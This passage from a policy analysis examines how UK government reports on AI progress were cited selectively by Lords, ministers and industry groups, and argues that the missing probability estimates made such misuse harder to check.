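Personal contacts also helped. McLean told the Lords in November 2023 that she had encouraged her counterparts in other countries to join the panel. The writers had not yet drafted a summary, so anyone who had agreed to join by then cannot have done so because of how it described the disagreement.

### A speed to suit every reader

A less favourable reading is that readers could choose whichever speed of progress supported what they already wanted. Tayyar Madabushi used the disagreement to argue against early regulation, and techUK used the evidence on scaling to argue for investment. John McDermid, one of the interim report's senior advisers, recommended it particularly to people who wanted to apply the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. A reader who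 feared missing the benefits of AI could have quoted the experts who expected a slowdown.

There is good evidence that people drew opposite conclusions from the documents, but much less that the missing date was the reason. Most of these people had worked on AI for years and would probably have held the same opinions without the reports. Some readers, such as Okolo, repeated the full range without using it to support anything.

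Giving a date instead of a range would not, by itself, have stopped readers from using the reports selectively. DSIT did publish a date with a probability, but the Lords committee attributed it to a different group of people, removed the words "more than", and went on to call the most serious concerns exaggerated.

When a report publishes a probability, readers can check how others used it. Anyone who compares the two documents can see what happened to DSIT's 10%. Nobody can make that comparison when a politician describes extremely rapid progress as improbable, because Bengio's team never gave it a probability. If they had published an estimate of, say, 30%, the politician could still have ignored it, but a journalist or a member of the opposition could have asked why.

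### How much difference the reports made

Citations and speeches show that people used the reports, but not that the reports changed what those people did. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute one day after the GO-Science paper appeared, but his government had already put £100 million into a taskforce that did similar work, and it must have planned the institute before the paper was published. Ministers may have read drafts, but they may equally have commissioned the papers to explain a decision they had already made.

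The Lords committee's request for warning indicators is a clearer case. A member asked McLean about them, she explained why they did not exist, and the committee quoted her answer just before its recommendation. However, the committee was responding to her spoken answer. GO-Science's paper had made a similar suggestion, but neither McLean nor the member mentioned it in that exchange.

No one appears to have published a survey or interview study of how officials used any of the three documents. Researchers would need to find out whether officials read more than the summary, how soon they expected advanced AI before and after reading the document, and whether they changed a plan as a result. Officials might exaggerate how much they had read, so researchers would also want to compare drafts of departments' plans from before and after publication.

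GO-Science is best placed to start because its staff run the scenario workshops. They could ask each department to write down its plan before the workshop and to report six months later what it had changed.
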